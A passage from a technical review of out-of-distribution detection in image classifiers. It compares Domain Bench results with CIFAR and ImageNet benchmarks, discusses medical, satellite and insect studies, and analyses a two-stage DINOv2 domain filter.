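Yang and colleagues contrast their results with the same methods' strong performance on CIFAR and ImageNet. Domain Bench has no multi-domain training set, so this comparison relies on published figures. The table compares Domain Bench's average AUROC for foreign images, using the label-trained ResNet-50, with the far-OOD results that Zhang and colleagues report. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

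| Training set | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Bench, ten datasets | 87.4 | 87.6 | 94.4 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8 | 79.8 | 69.4 | 82.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 74.7 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet | 85.2 | 89.5 | 74.3 | 90.2 |

Single-domain training isn't worse overall than multi-domain training. The Domain Bench average is higher than CIFAR-100's on every score and higher than those of all four multi-domain sets on Mahalanobis. On the other three scores, it is two to four points below CIFAR-10's and ImageNet-200's. Including Rock would lower the Domain Bench averages by at most two points.

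The comparison is loose because Domain Bench and OpenOOD use different foreign images. Domain Bench includes the four far-OOD collections that OpenOOD uses for CIFAR (digits, house numbers, textures and scenes), but it also tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and X-rays. The detailed results for Colon can be averaged over only the four shared collections, which gives a closer match.

Several later papers reprint FPR@95 results under the OpenOOD protocol. The softmax and Mahalanobis figures below come from *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) for CIFAR-10 and from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) for CIFAR-100. The energy figures for both datasets come from *OODD* (2025). That paper's definition of FPR@95 appears to treat ID as the positive class, so the energy row is less certain than the other rows.

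| Score | Colon | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 73.1 | 41.7 | 56.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 15.7 | 32.2 | 72.3 |

The nearest-neighbour score has an FPR@95 of 16.2% on Colon, 53.7% on CIFAR-100, and 34.1% on ImageNet, whose out-of-distribution images come from other datasets.

The energy score supports the Rochester account, since it is worse on Colon than on either CIFAR set. The distance scores contradict it, because they detect foreign images much better with the colon classifier. Softmax gives the same result for Colon and CIFAR-100. Even on handwritten digits, which the abstract uses as its example of an absurd failure, softmax has an FPR@95 of 38.2% for Colon, 23.6% for CIFAR-10 and 57.2% for CIFAR-100. Missing digits is therefore a common weakness of the softmax score, and training on a hundred varied classes doesn't prevent it.

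As on Colon and EuroSAT, detection on CIFAR-100 is worse for far OOD images than for near ones. Softmax AUROC falls from 80.3% on near images to 77.8% on far ones, and energy AUROC falls from 80.9% to 79.8%. If this pattern were a sign of domain feature collapse, CIFAR-100 would have to count as collapsed too.

These comparisons can't show that a single domain has no effect, because too much else differs. The colon classifier has six classes and 99.7% accuracy, compared with a hundred classes and 77.3% accuracy for the CIFAR-100 classifier. OpenOOD trains a smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR for 100 epochs, while the Domain Bench ResNet-50 starts from ImageNet weights, which may help it respond to foreign images.

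### What a matched control would need

A fair test would change only the number of domains in the training set. Suppose there are six domains with several classes each. One network trains on six classes from a single domain, another on three classes from each of two domains, and a third on one class from each of the six. All three have the same architecture, number of images per class, image size and number of weight updates. They start from random weights because pretraining on ImageNet would expose them all to many domains. The foreign test images come from collections that none of the networks trained on. If training on a single domain causes the failure, detection should improve as the number of training domains rises.

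Accuracy is harder to match because telling tissue from satellite images is easier than telling two tissues apart, so the mixed networks would usually classify better. The experimenter could choose classes that are easy in every condition, or compare the networks at points in training where their accuracy is equal.

The mixed training sets may also contain images that resemble the test images. For example, greyscale clothing images show small bright shapes on a black background, as digit images do, so a network trained partly on clothing could score digits as closer to its training data. Rotating the domains between training and testing would average out much of this effect.

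Such an experiment could also test whether adding a second training domain improves detection of a third only a little, as it might. In a network trained on three tissue types and three kinds of land use, features that separate tissue from satellite images help with classification, so training should preserve them. But the theorem gives no reason to expect training to preserve a feature that tissue and satellite images share and digits lack. A small improvement would make CIFAR-100's poor results on digits less surprising.

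### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

The Semantic Shift Benchmark holds the domain fixed and varies how much the new classes differ from the known ones. Vaze and colleagues proposed it in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) to separate changes of class from low-level changes in the images. According to *SphOR* (2025), it uses three datasets with closely related classes (bird species, aircraft models and car models) and divides the unknown classes into easy and hard by their similarity to the known classes.

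Domain Bench has no such grading. A random third of the car models would probably include some that differ from a known model only in the year and others that look like nothing in the training set, so an average score would reveal little about how well a detector handles either kind. The Semantic Shift Benchmark grades its classes, but its three fine-grained tests contain no foreign images. A detector that relied too heavily on shared features would do badly on it, but one that missed digits or X-rays could still score well. Adding Domain Bench's eight foreign collections to the Semantic Shift Benchmark's graded classes would test for both failures.

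Vaze and colleagues also found that a network's accuracy on known classes correlates strongly with how well it detects unknown ones. If the classifier was well trained, using its largest logit as the score could match or beat specialised methods. Accuracy may therefore explain part of the variation between datasets in Domain Bench.

The Rochester group's 2026 paper gives ResNet-50 accuracies for eight datasets, and its 2025 paper gives softmax AUROC for the same eight. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is +0.87 for withheld classes, which agrees with Vaze and colleagues, and +0.83 for foreign images. Both correlations are statistically significant, but other differences between the datasets could explain them.

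Across Yang and colleagues' own datasets, the more accurate classifiers detected foreign images better with the softmax score. This is evidence against their claim that optimising a network better for its classes necessarily makes it worse at recognising other domains, although training one network further on one dataset could still have that effect. Some of the poor softmax results, such as those on Food and kidney tissue, may come from classifiers that are often unsure about known images too.

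### Detectors that learn to recognise a dataset

Some detectors have settings that the developer must choose, such as the number of neighbours $k$ or the ceiling in ReAct. Domain Bench chooses them using ID validation images and the Tiny ImageNet validation set, but Tiny ImageNet is also one of the eight foreign test collections. For CIFAR, OpenOOD prevents direct overlap by validating on 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and testing on other classes. Yang and colleagues use OpenOOD's code but don't state whether they keep that separation.

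Even when the fitting and test images are separate, a detector could learn what is typical of one collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect for methods that fit a score on OOD images. They tested the same method in two ways. In the usual test, the method is fitted on half of an OOD dataset and scored on the other half. In the stricter test, it is fitted on every OOD dataset except the one used for scoring. The difference between the two AUROCs is the part of the reported gain that comes from recognising a particular dataset.

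A two-dimensional example shows how large the difference can be. ID features form a round Gaussian cloud centred on $(0,0)$ with a standard deviation of 1, and textures and scenes form clouds of the same shape centred on $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Textures and scenes are both shifted by 1 along the first axis, so that axis helps detect both. But a linear detector trained on textures will mostly use the second axis, where textures differ most from ID features. Its AUROC is 98.7% on new textures and 3.7% on scenes. A detector that used only the first axis would have an AUROC of 76.0% on both.

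Lee and Kang found a milder version of this in real networks, using 11 published ImageNet models and six architectures they trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives average AUROC in per cent.

| What the method learns from OOD images | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8 | 80.8 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 85.2 | 80.4 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
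| A linear score on all features | 94.5 | 74.7 | 98.9 | 91.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear score looks almost 14 points better than a detector that never saw an OOD image, but it is six points worse when tested on a new OOD dataset. On ImageNet, it keeps some of its advantage on new OOD datasets. Checking the fit on fresh images from the OOD dataset used for fitting would not have revealed this drop.

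The number of fitted parameters explains little of this gap. Lee and Kang enlarged a network from 13 parameters to about 540,000 while keeping the same 13 measures as input, and the gap grew by only 1.6 points. Whether the input showed *which* known class an image resembled mattered more. The 13 measures describe distances to the known classes without identifying them. Replacing these measures with 13 random directions in feature space, which can identify a class, made the gap several times as large. Foreign images from one collection may tend to fall near particular known classes, and a detector can learn that pattern instead of a general sign of unfamiliarity.

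The common practice of choosing a single constant on the OOD dataset that the benchmark reserves for validation did not inflate results on either training set. Domain Bench does something close to this, since none of its unfiltered detectors fits a direction on OOD images. Removing Tiny ImageNet from the Colon averages also raises FPR@95 only slightly, from 12.5% to 13.9% for Mahalanobis and from 13.2% to 14.4% for nearest neighbour. The overlap between tuning and testing is a flaw, but it probably has only a small effect on the unfiltered results.

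Dataset identity is a bigger concern for the linear "oracle" of Li and colleagues, which was trained and tested on the same OOD collections. Its AUROC is probably higher than any linear detector could achieve on an OOD collection it wasn't trained on.

### Known classes among the OOD images

A class-split test also fails if a supposedly unknown class was in the training data. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this mistake while testing a detector on scanned documents. Memos were the OOD class, but both the network's training data and the detector's reference data included them. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, and its AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. Removing memos from the training data and retraining the network raised its AUROC to 91.1%. The same correction raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 55.5% to 93.7%.

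The mistake is recognisable because a classifier trained with labels can separate the leaked class, which the network has learned, almost perfectly from the others, while detectors without access to those labels do badly. Balachandran checked for this pattern in 20 deliberately leaked cases and 32 clean ones. The check identified 18 of the leaked cases and wrongly flagged one clean case. Among 24 standard pairs of training and OOD datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair rather than a leak.

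Domain Bench should be free of this error because each split has its own training set and a newly trained network. However, one Rochester result resembles it. The Mahalanobis distance on frozen DINOv2 features did far worse than chance on withheld colon tissue. The problems already discussed with the score or the features are more likely causes than a leak, but the result justifies checking the reference data.

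Pretraining creates a weaker form of exposure. All 200 Tiny ImageNet classes come from ImageNet, so a ResNet-50 that starts from ImageNet weights has already trained on these classes, which are foreign classes in Domain Bench. This could make those classes easier to detect. The contrastive ResNet-50, which started from scratch, did worse on foreign images, but its training differed in other ways too, so the cause is unclear.

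The foreign collections may also contain known classes. According to Balachandran, Bitterwolf and colleagues found images of known classes in widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet, and these images made up more than half of some sets. OpenOOD removed Tiny ImageNet and scene images that overlapped with CIFAR classes, but Domain Bench has different classes, so other overlaps can remain. Pizza, guacamole and ice cream are classes in both the Food dataset and Tiny ImageNet. A food classifier trained on pizza should accept a photograph of pizza from either dataset.

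These three classes make up only 1.5% of Tiny ImageNet, and FPR@95 allows a detector to miss 5% of the OOD images, so they can't explain an average FPR@95 above 50% on Food. But they show that a dataset with a different name isn't necessarily a different domain.

### When the withheld class looks typical

Sometimes a withheld class is new but lies in the middle of the known ones. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (*Testing the Test*, 2026) studied this with three ten-class datasets: Fashion, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They withheld one class at a time and applied three detectors that use no labels, either to raw pixels or to the features of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images.

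The AUROC was below 50% in only 3% of cases with Fashion pixels but in 43% of cases with CIFAR-10 pixels, so for many withheld CIFAR-10 classes the unknown images looked more typical than the known ones. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because it would then fail for the classes it had previously detected, and the developer doesn't know in advance which kind of new class will arrive.

Ascárate and colleagues propose a check based on each image's $k$ nearest neighbours. Their index is the average share of neighbours that belong to a different class:

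$$L_k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\text{neighbours of image } i \text{ with another label}}{k}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images. If ten classes were equally common and the features were unrelated to class, the index would be about 0.9. It was 0.24 for Fashion pixels and 0.76 for CIFAR-10 pixels, so neighbours in CIFAR-10 pixel space provide little information about class.

They call this quantity leakage, but it measures overlap between classes, not leaked training data. When Balachandran applied a reimplementation of the index to the 52 leaked and clean cases, it separated them no better than chance. A leaked class can form a separate cluster even though it is in the detector's reference data.

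The warning applies most directly to the frozen features in Domain Bench, which are also used without training on labels. Their near-chance averages for withheld butterflies and playing cards could combine some splits with an AUROC well above 50% and others well below. Withholding a third of the classes together may also hide inversions that affect single classes. No one has published the index for DINOv2 features on these datasets, although it would take little computation.

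The warning applies less to networks trained on labels. Ascárate and colleagues argue that a class-split test may not define one consistent idea of an anomaly. Without labels, a detector has no basis for scoring a new garment as more anomalous than a familiar garment in an odd position. Labels for the known classes give some indication of which differences matter, so the task is better defined, though still difficult. Low overlap doesn't guarantee success either. Fashion had the lowest index in pixel space, but the label-trained ResNet-50 in Domain Bench still had a softmax FPR@95 of 75.6% on Fashion's withheld classes.

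### Small samples of splits and unequal networks

Five random splits cover at most a third of the 15 ways to withhold two of Yoga's six poses, and at most 6% of the 84 ways to withhold three of Colon's nine tissues. One unusual class can strongly affect the result when so few are withheld, whereas a butterfly split averages over 25 withheld species. With five splits, the spread in the group's 2026 results implies standard errors of about 6 points for Colon and 11 for Yoga, which are too large to rank detectors that differ by a few points on either dataset. Comparing detectors split by split would be more precise, because the choice of withheld classes affects all of them.

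The ResNet-50s also receive 64-by-64-pixel images, while the DINOv2 models receive 224-by-224-pixel images, so a difference in their results could come from the extra detail as well as from the training. Enlarging tiny images can leave blur that identifies the collection they came from. Zhang and colleagues excluded two resized collections from OpenOOD because artefacts made their images trivial to detect. In Domain Bench, such cues could make foreign images easier to detect at the larger size.

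Comparing DINOv2 before and after label training avoids this problem because the image size stays the same. In that comparison, label training clearly harms the detection of foreign images, but the result doesn't show that a varied training set would have done less harm. The size of the effect may also depend on the learning rate, which is 0.0001 in the main text and 0.00001 in the appendix.

Domain Bench also lacks known classes imaged under new conditions, such as familiar tissue from another hospital's scanner. Without such images, a detector could do well on Domain Bench by rejecting anything that looks slightly different from the training set, including many inputs the classifier would have labelled correctly. OpenOOD has a separate ImageNet test that adds images with corruptions, changes of style and different sampling to the in-distribution test set. Zhang and colleagues found this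 test significantly challenging for every method they tried.

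## What other groups found in medical, satellite and farm images

Other groups have studied narrow image collections like those in Domain Bench. Their results are relevant to both the discarding account, in which training on labels removes what all the training images share, and the masking account, in which variation unrelated to the classes hides new classes. None of these studies includes a matched network trained on varied images, so they cannot show that a narrow training set causes a failure. Several do show how much of the signal a trained network retains, and in which layers.

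### Foreign images in three medical collections

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 post-hoc scores on three medical classifiers. They sorted the test images into covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD groups. The far-OOD images came from other medical applications or other parts of the body.

| Training images | Known classes | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
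|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides (MIDOG) | Dividing cells, lookalikes, neither | Two other scanners | Six other tumour types | Cervical and breast cells in other stains |
| Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Six instruments, no instrument | Medium and heavy smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain MRI (OASIS-3) | Healthy, Alzheimer's disease | Another MRI type, another scanner | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | Heart and abdomen |

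The benchmark's "near" and "far" categories correspond only loosely to in-domain and out-of-domain OOD. For instance, brain CT scans count as near, although they are a different kind of image from the training data. All the far images are medical, so the benchmark has no unrelated images such as handwritten digits.

The next table gives AUROC in per cent, first for near-OOD and then for far-OOD images. The method in the last row combines Mahalanobis distances from layers throughout the network, while the other methods use only the final layers.

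| Score | Tumour slides | Surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 55.9 / 80.9 | 50.2 / 32.5 | 53.5 / 78.5 |
| Energy | 56.9 / 84.5 | 40.2 / 34.3 | 49.4 / 69.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6 / 90.2 | 55.4 / 37.8 | 97.7 / 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2 / 90.9 | 76.5 / 51.5 | 96.2 / 100 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 52.2 / 60.7 | 67.7 / 35.5 | 71.7 / 99.9 |
| ViM | 62.7 / 84.8 | 81.1 / 55.3 | 98.4 / 100 |
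| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | 91.8 / 100 | 97.1 / 98.5 | 99.5 / 100 |

The brain network is the clearest evidence against the discarding account. It has only two classes, so if it had fully collapsed, its features would vary along little more than a single direction. Yet Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour and ViM all separated heart and abdominal scans from brain scans perfectly, with an FPR@95 of zero. Softmax and energy did much worse on the same network, which fits the narrower claim that the logits lose most of what the features contain. The test was small, with at most 50 foreign scans. The network was also trained on only 857 scans, so it may have kept more variation than the larger Rochester networks.

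On tumour slides, as in the Colon results, distance scores did better than scores based on logits. FPR@95 on the foreign cells was 35% for nearest neighbour and 37% for Mahalanobis, compared with 63% for both softmax and energy. Distance scores therefore detected many of the foreign cells, but with enough false alarms that a hospital would notice.

Relative Mahalanobis helps to locate the signal because it uses only the directions that separate the class means, of which this network has at most two. On the foreign slides its AUROC was 60.7%, against 90.9% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so most of the usable evidence lay outside those directions. The geometric account predicts this, but it does not predict that the ordinary distance could still detect the evidence there. Relative Mahalanobis also did worse than the ordinary distance on near-OOD images in all three collections, although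 it was designed to detect them better.

The surgery network's results most closely resemble the failure that Yang and colleagues describe. No final-layer score in the table had an AUROC above 55.3% on polyps and eye surgery. Mahalanobis and ViM did better on near-OOD images than on far ones. In the highlighted Domain Bench results, only scores based on logits showed this reversal. The multi-layer score reached 98.5%, so earlier layers contained the information needed to detect OOD images, and the final layers had either lost or obscured it.

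However, the design of the surgery test could also explain its result. One of the known classes is "no instrument", and 990 of the 1,000 polyp images contain no instrument. For those images, a confident answer of "no instrument" is correct, and they are not OOD if OOD means a new class. The ID test frames also all come from a single operation that was not in the training data. If that patient looks unusual, OOD images can appear closer to the training data than the ID frames do.

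The smoke test has a related problem. Four of the five operations that supply its smoky frames were also in the training set, while the clear frames come only from the new operation. This may help explain why the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 24% on medium smoke, so it usually ranked smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones. Gutbrod and colleagues instead say that smoke often drifts through parts of the picture that contain no instrument, and that encoding those parts does little to help a classifier identify instruments. Only their explanation would support the discarding account.

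Frames of robotic instruments in operations on pigs show that a score can miss information the features contain. When the classifier labelled these frames as a grasper, its average probability was 94%, compared with 79% for in-distribution frames with the same label. On the pig operations, softmax had an AUROC of 34.6%, nearest neighbour 40.9% and Mahalanobis 94.8%. Nearest neighbour and Mahalanobis use the same features, so the signal was probably in the low-variance directions that only Mahalanobis magnifies.

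Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that uniform images may help distance scores, contrary to the Rochester expectation that a narrow domain makes foreign images harder to detect. Pixel intensities vary less in their slides and surgical frames than in ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 against 0.23, and medical classifiers usually have few classes. Both could make the features of known images more compact. The group leaves this question for future work.

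*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) covers chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. Its unrelated images include digits, photographs of objects, random noise and, for the chest classifiers, X-rays of other body parts. Many detectors adequately separated these from chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

The best detector on average was a simple binary classifier that used the features of the penultimate layer. For unrelated images, it was trained on three foreign collections and tested on others. Its success suggests that the features had not lost all the information that distinguishes foreign images, and that some of it carried over between collections. We can infer less about ordinary post-hoc scores, because fitting them on ID data alone involves no foreign examples.

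### New tumours and unseen diseases

Two of the tumour types in OpenMIBOOD come from the same institute, scanner and staining protocol as the training slides, so they isolate a change of tissue from changes caused by the scanner or stain. The multi-layer Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 71.5% on one (FPR@95 of 84%) and 73.8% on the other (FPR@95 of 87%). On the tumour types that also differed in scanner or stain, its AUROC was at least 98.9%.

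The same score also flagged the *known* tumour type when it came from other scanners, with AUROCs of 98.6% and 99.8%, so it was mostly detecting the imaging set-up. A hospital using it might reject slides from a new scanner while accepting an unfamiliar tumour, which is the kind of error described in the masking account. The detector performed poorly on the two same-scanner tumours even though its layer weights came from a validation set that included examples of every near-OOD tumour type.

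A new tumour type isn't clearly a new class. Gutbrod and colleagues treat it as a semantic shift, but the classifier is trained to identify dividing cells, and those labels don't change with the tumour type. Training on them doesn't require a network to represent the tumour type, so weak detection could result from the network discarding this information, and not only from masking. Whether a detector should reject dividing cells from a new tumour type depends on how well the classifier still recognises them.

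In a more conventional test, Cao and colleagues trained on ten chest conditions and withheld four others: an enlarged heart, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs. No detector was significantly more accurate than chance across all repeated trials, on either frontal or side views. This included detectors that learned from examples of one withheld condition and had to recognise the other three.

Those results support the general finding that new classes are harder to detect than foreign images, but the cause is unclear. Both label-trained features and autoencoders failed, and the images may contain too little visible evidence of the new disease.

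### How the signal changes from layer to layer

If training on labels discards shared features, those features should fade towards the network's output. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, looked for OOD signals after every operation in ResNet-18 and VGG16 networks. They trained each network to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays without medical devices.

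In one test, the detector had to flag X-rays that showed a pacemaker. In the other, it was trained only on images of men and had to flag images of women. Sex then behaves like a domain feature, because it is the same in every training image. The table gives AUROC in per cent for ResNet-18.

| Mahalanobis distance measured at | Pacemaker | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Best single layer | 75.1 | 72.2 |
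| All layers, summed | 64.5 | 64.3 |
| All layers except the last hidden layer, summed | 71.4 | 70.3 |

The last hidden layer, where the distance is usually measured, was close to the worst choice, and leaving it out of the sum over layers improved the result by six to seven points. VGG16 showed a similar gap on images of women, with 55.2% at the last hidden layer and 76.3% at the best one. Softmax had an AUROC below 59% in both tests on both networks.

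Anthony and Kamnitsas divided ResNet-18 into four parts by depth. Pacemakers were easiest to detect in the deepest part, just before the network's final stages, rather than in early layers. Images of women were easiest to detect one part earlier. Grey squares pasted onto the X-rays showed up best in earlier layers, and white rings at yet another depth. No single layer or fixed weighting was best for everything. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unusual image will arrive can't choose the best layer in advance, so the results for the best layer are upper limits on performance in practice.

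These tests are consistent with the idea that the classifier discards information, but the last hidden layer may still hold that information and the Mahalanobis distance may use it badly. All the X-rays come from one collection, so the tests cover features that the training images share, but not foreign images. An X-ray of a woman with pleural effusion also belongs to a known class, so the classifier should recognise the condition rather than reject the image.

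In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) used a better measure of what each layer contains. They trained a second classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from the layer, so the result depends less on the choice of score. Their main network was a ResNet-50 for the EuroSAT satellite images. In each of ten tests, they withheld one of the ten land types from training. In another test, they trained on images from the western half of Europe and treated those from the eastern half as OOD.

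The table gives FPR@95 in per cent for five of the ten layers they tested. The middle column averages the ten withheld land types.

| Layer, out of 217 | Withheld land type | Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.6 | 31.8 |
| 48 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| 139 | 4.2 | 22.7 |
| 199 | 10.0 | 63.6 |
| 211 | 11.7 | 76.5 |

From layer 48 to layer 211, the error for new land types doubled, but the error for Eastern Europe rose more than eightfold. The network kept most of the information that separates land types but lost much of the information that separates regions, which it did not need to predict the labels. This is the best evidence from outside Rochester for the discarding account.

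Ekim and colleagues found a similar loss in a network that maps buildings after disasters. They trained it on images from Hurricane Matthew and used images from an earthquake in Mexico as the OOD set. FPR@95 was 11% in the first convolutional layer and 97% in the last. Across five pairs of image sets, the last layer had the highest average error of the ten layers tested, at 80.5%.

Neither layer study measured the network before it trained on the narrow task. Ekim and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, and the last layers of that network may already have contained little information about European regions. Comparing the same layers before and after training would show how much of this information training on the labels removed. Satellite images of Eastern and Western Europe also differ far less from each other than from images of digits, so a network could lose the regional difference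 and still respond strongly to an image from another domain.

The satellite results also have an inconsistency. Ekim and colleagues write that they used the best layer for each experiment, but the second classifier's main result for withheld highways is an FPR@95 of 78%, close to the first layer's 83% and far from the best layer's 8%. The other main EuroSAT results also mostly resemble the first layer's. The comparison between layers doesn't depend on these main results, but the reported limits on detection may be too pessimistic.

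### Unseen land types and insects

Ekim and colleagues also propose a detector that needs no labelled OOD images. It clusters the features of known images and unlabelled new images, treats clusters with few known images as OOD, and trains a classifier on those provisional labels. Its AUROC was 100% for withheld seas and lakes and 97% for forests, but only 56% for highways.

Highways may be hard to detect because most of a highway tile isn't road. The fields and houses around the road belong to known classes, so the network recognises much of the image. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis. It also resembles masking, since the second classifier could detect highways well from middle-layer features.

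On the same ten tests, the simple scores had reported average AUROCs of 90% (softmax), 89% (energy) and 85% (Mahalanobis). These averages are weak evidence that new land types are easy to detect, because they come from a table that doesn't match the paper's individual results. The table gives the new detector an average of 95%, whereas its ten results average 87.5%. It also gives a standard deviation of two points, although the results range from 56% to 100%.

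Ekim and colleagues left non-satellite images out of these tests because they expect such images to be easier to detect than changes within satellite data. Yang and colleagues disagree, and without them the study can't show which view is right.

*Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification* (Saadati, Balu and colleagues, 2023) compared detection methods based on softmax, Mahalanobis distance and energy, in a study of farm insects with 142 species and two million photographs. The OOD images were insects of other species, plants and animals that aren't insects, ImageNet photographs without insects, and human faces.

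The energy score performed best on all four sets, whereas distance scores did best in most of the medical tests. Energy worked better on unseen insects and ImageNet photographs than on the other two sets. The discarding account predicts that a detector will find an unfamiliar beetle more easily than a human face, as happened here. It explains the good result on ImageNet less well, because those photographs also come from outside the training domain. Saadati and colleagues suggest that the network's pretraining had already covered similar pictures, and that pretraining on large, varied collections may make detection more robust.

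The insect photographs share a subject but were taken with different imaging set-ups, and many have leaves or trees in the background. Pictures of other wildlife have similar backgrounds, so the network could confuse them with insect pictures even if it hadn't discarded any information. The study also lacks a comparison with a frozen pretrained network, which would show whether training on insects made faces harder to detect.

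The study's most useful evidence, from a different experiment, bears on the Rochester claim that better classification necessarily means worse recognition of other domains. Saadati and colleagues trained 15 classifiers for each of three architectures, with accuracies from 80% to 97.5%, and tested them on the non-insect wildlife. With ResNet-50, the energy score improved as accuracy rose. With two much larger networks the relationship disappeared, and softmax and Mahalanobis improved slightly or not at all. The study reports no steady decline for any of the three scores.

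## Domain filtering as a first-stage check

Frozen DINOv2 features detect images from outside the training domain almost perfectly but often miss new classes. A classifier trained on labels usually does better on new classes and worse on images from other domains. In 2025 Yang and colleagues combined the two, starting with a domain filter that compares each image with the training images in DINOv2 feature space and rejects it if it is too far from them. Images that pass are then scored with an ordinary post-hoc method on the trained classifier.

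### The algorithm

The developer sets up the filter once, from the training images:

1. Run every training image through the frozen DINOv2 model and store its feature vector.
2. Measure each training image's distance to its 50th nearest training image.
3. Set the threshold $t_d$ at the 99th percentile of these distances.

Each new image $x$ then faces up to two checks:

4. Measure the distance $d_{50}(x)$ from its DINOv2 features to the 50th nearest training image, and reject the image if this exceeds $t_d$.
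5. Otherwise, compute a post-hoc score $S(x)$ from the classifier's own features or logits, and reject the image if this exceeds a second threshold $\lambda$.

In short, the detector rejects $x$ when

$$d_{50}(x) > t_d \quad\text{or}\quad S(x) > \lambda$$

If 10,000 new tiles of known tissue types reach the colon classifier, the filter rejects about 100 of them, because the threshold is set so that 1% of training distances exceed it. Calibrating on training images is reasonable here because DINOv2 was not fine-tuned on them, so new tiles of the same kind should have similar distances. In the classifier's own feature space, training images cluster more tightly than new ones, so the same rule would reject more than 1% of new tiles of known types.

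The second stage adds its own false alarms. If it flags 5% of the 9,900 known tiles that pass the filter, it rejects another 495, bringing the detector's total to 595. The filter's 100 false alarms may also outnumber the foreign images it catches. If ten chest X-rays arrive among the 10,000 tiles and the filter catches them all, only about one in eleven of its rejections is a foreign image.

### Why not average the two scores?

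A domain filter uses the DINOv2 score to detect foreign images and the classifier's score for all other images. Yang and colleagues argue that averaging the two scores always gives worse detection than using the stronger score alone. The classifier's score would weaken the detection of foreign images, and the DINOv2 score would weaken the detection of new classes.

For example, suppose both scores are scaled so that ID images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a new tissue type has a mean classifier score of 3 and a mean DINOv2 score of 0, with the same standard deviation, and that the two scores are independent. The classifier's score alone has an AUROC of 98.3%. Averaging the two scores halves the difference in means to 1.5 but reduces the standard deviation only to 0.71, so the AUROC falls to 93.3%.

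The argument is weaker for foreign images. If their mean score is 8 on DINOv2 and 1 on the classifier, averaging the two scores still separates them almost perfectly. Taking the larger of the two scaled scores might also work about as well as a filter. The paper's experiments include neither alternative, so they don't show that filtering is better than combining the scores.

### Results with and without the filter

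The table gives the average FPR@95 in per cent over ten Domain Bench datasets, excluding Rock. Each pair shows the result before and after adding the filter.

| Network trained on labels | Second-stage score | Withheld classes | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 64.4 → 64.3 | 25.8 → 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 71.9 → 72.3 | 47.7 → 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 59.9 → 60.0 | 16.2 → 11.8 |
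| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbour | 61.9 → 65.2 | 25.4 → 3.2 |
| DINOv2 | ReAct | 64.2 → 64.3 | 36.4 → 3.7 |
| DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 62.5 → 62.1 | 18.5 → 2.9 |

The filter greatly improves detection of foreign images in five of the six rows and changes the average for withheld classes by at most 3.3 points. With ReAct on the colon classifier, FPR@95 for chest X-rays falls from 41.0% to 0.4%. The two-stage detector is more useful than frozen DINOv2 features alone, which detect foreign images even better but do worse on withheld classes.

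Yang and colleagues write that the filter significantly reduces the error on foreign images in every case, but this overstates the Mahalanobis results with ResNet-50. On Garbage, for example, the error fell only from 13.9% to 12.7%.

The filter's success shows that DINOv2 features contain usable domain information. It leaves open whether single-domain training removed that information from the classifier, although it has been presented as strong evidence for domain feature collapse. Adding a nearly perfect detector of foreign images should help any classifier that is weak at detecting them, whatever the cause. A CIFAR-100 classifier, which often fails to flag digits as out-of-distribution, would probably benefit too.

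### From a yes-or-no answer to a ranking

After filtering, the ResNet-50 results still range from 2.5% to 11.8% depending on the second-stage score, though this choice should hardly matter for foreign images if the filter already catches nearly all of them. The spread comes from how the experiment converted the detector's yes-or-no output into FPR@95, which requires a single score that ranks all the images.

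Suppose a test contains 10,000 known tiles and 1,000 chest X-rays, and the filter rejects 100 of the tiles and 990 of the X-rays. In use, it would catch 99% of the X-rays with a false positive rate of 1%. To compute FPR@95, the experimenter has to rank all 11,000 images and find the threshold that catches 950 X-rays. The result depends on how the ranking orders the rejected images:

- If every rejected image gets the same top score, the threshold flags all 100 rejected tiles, and FPR@95 is 1%.
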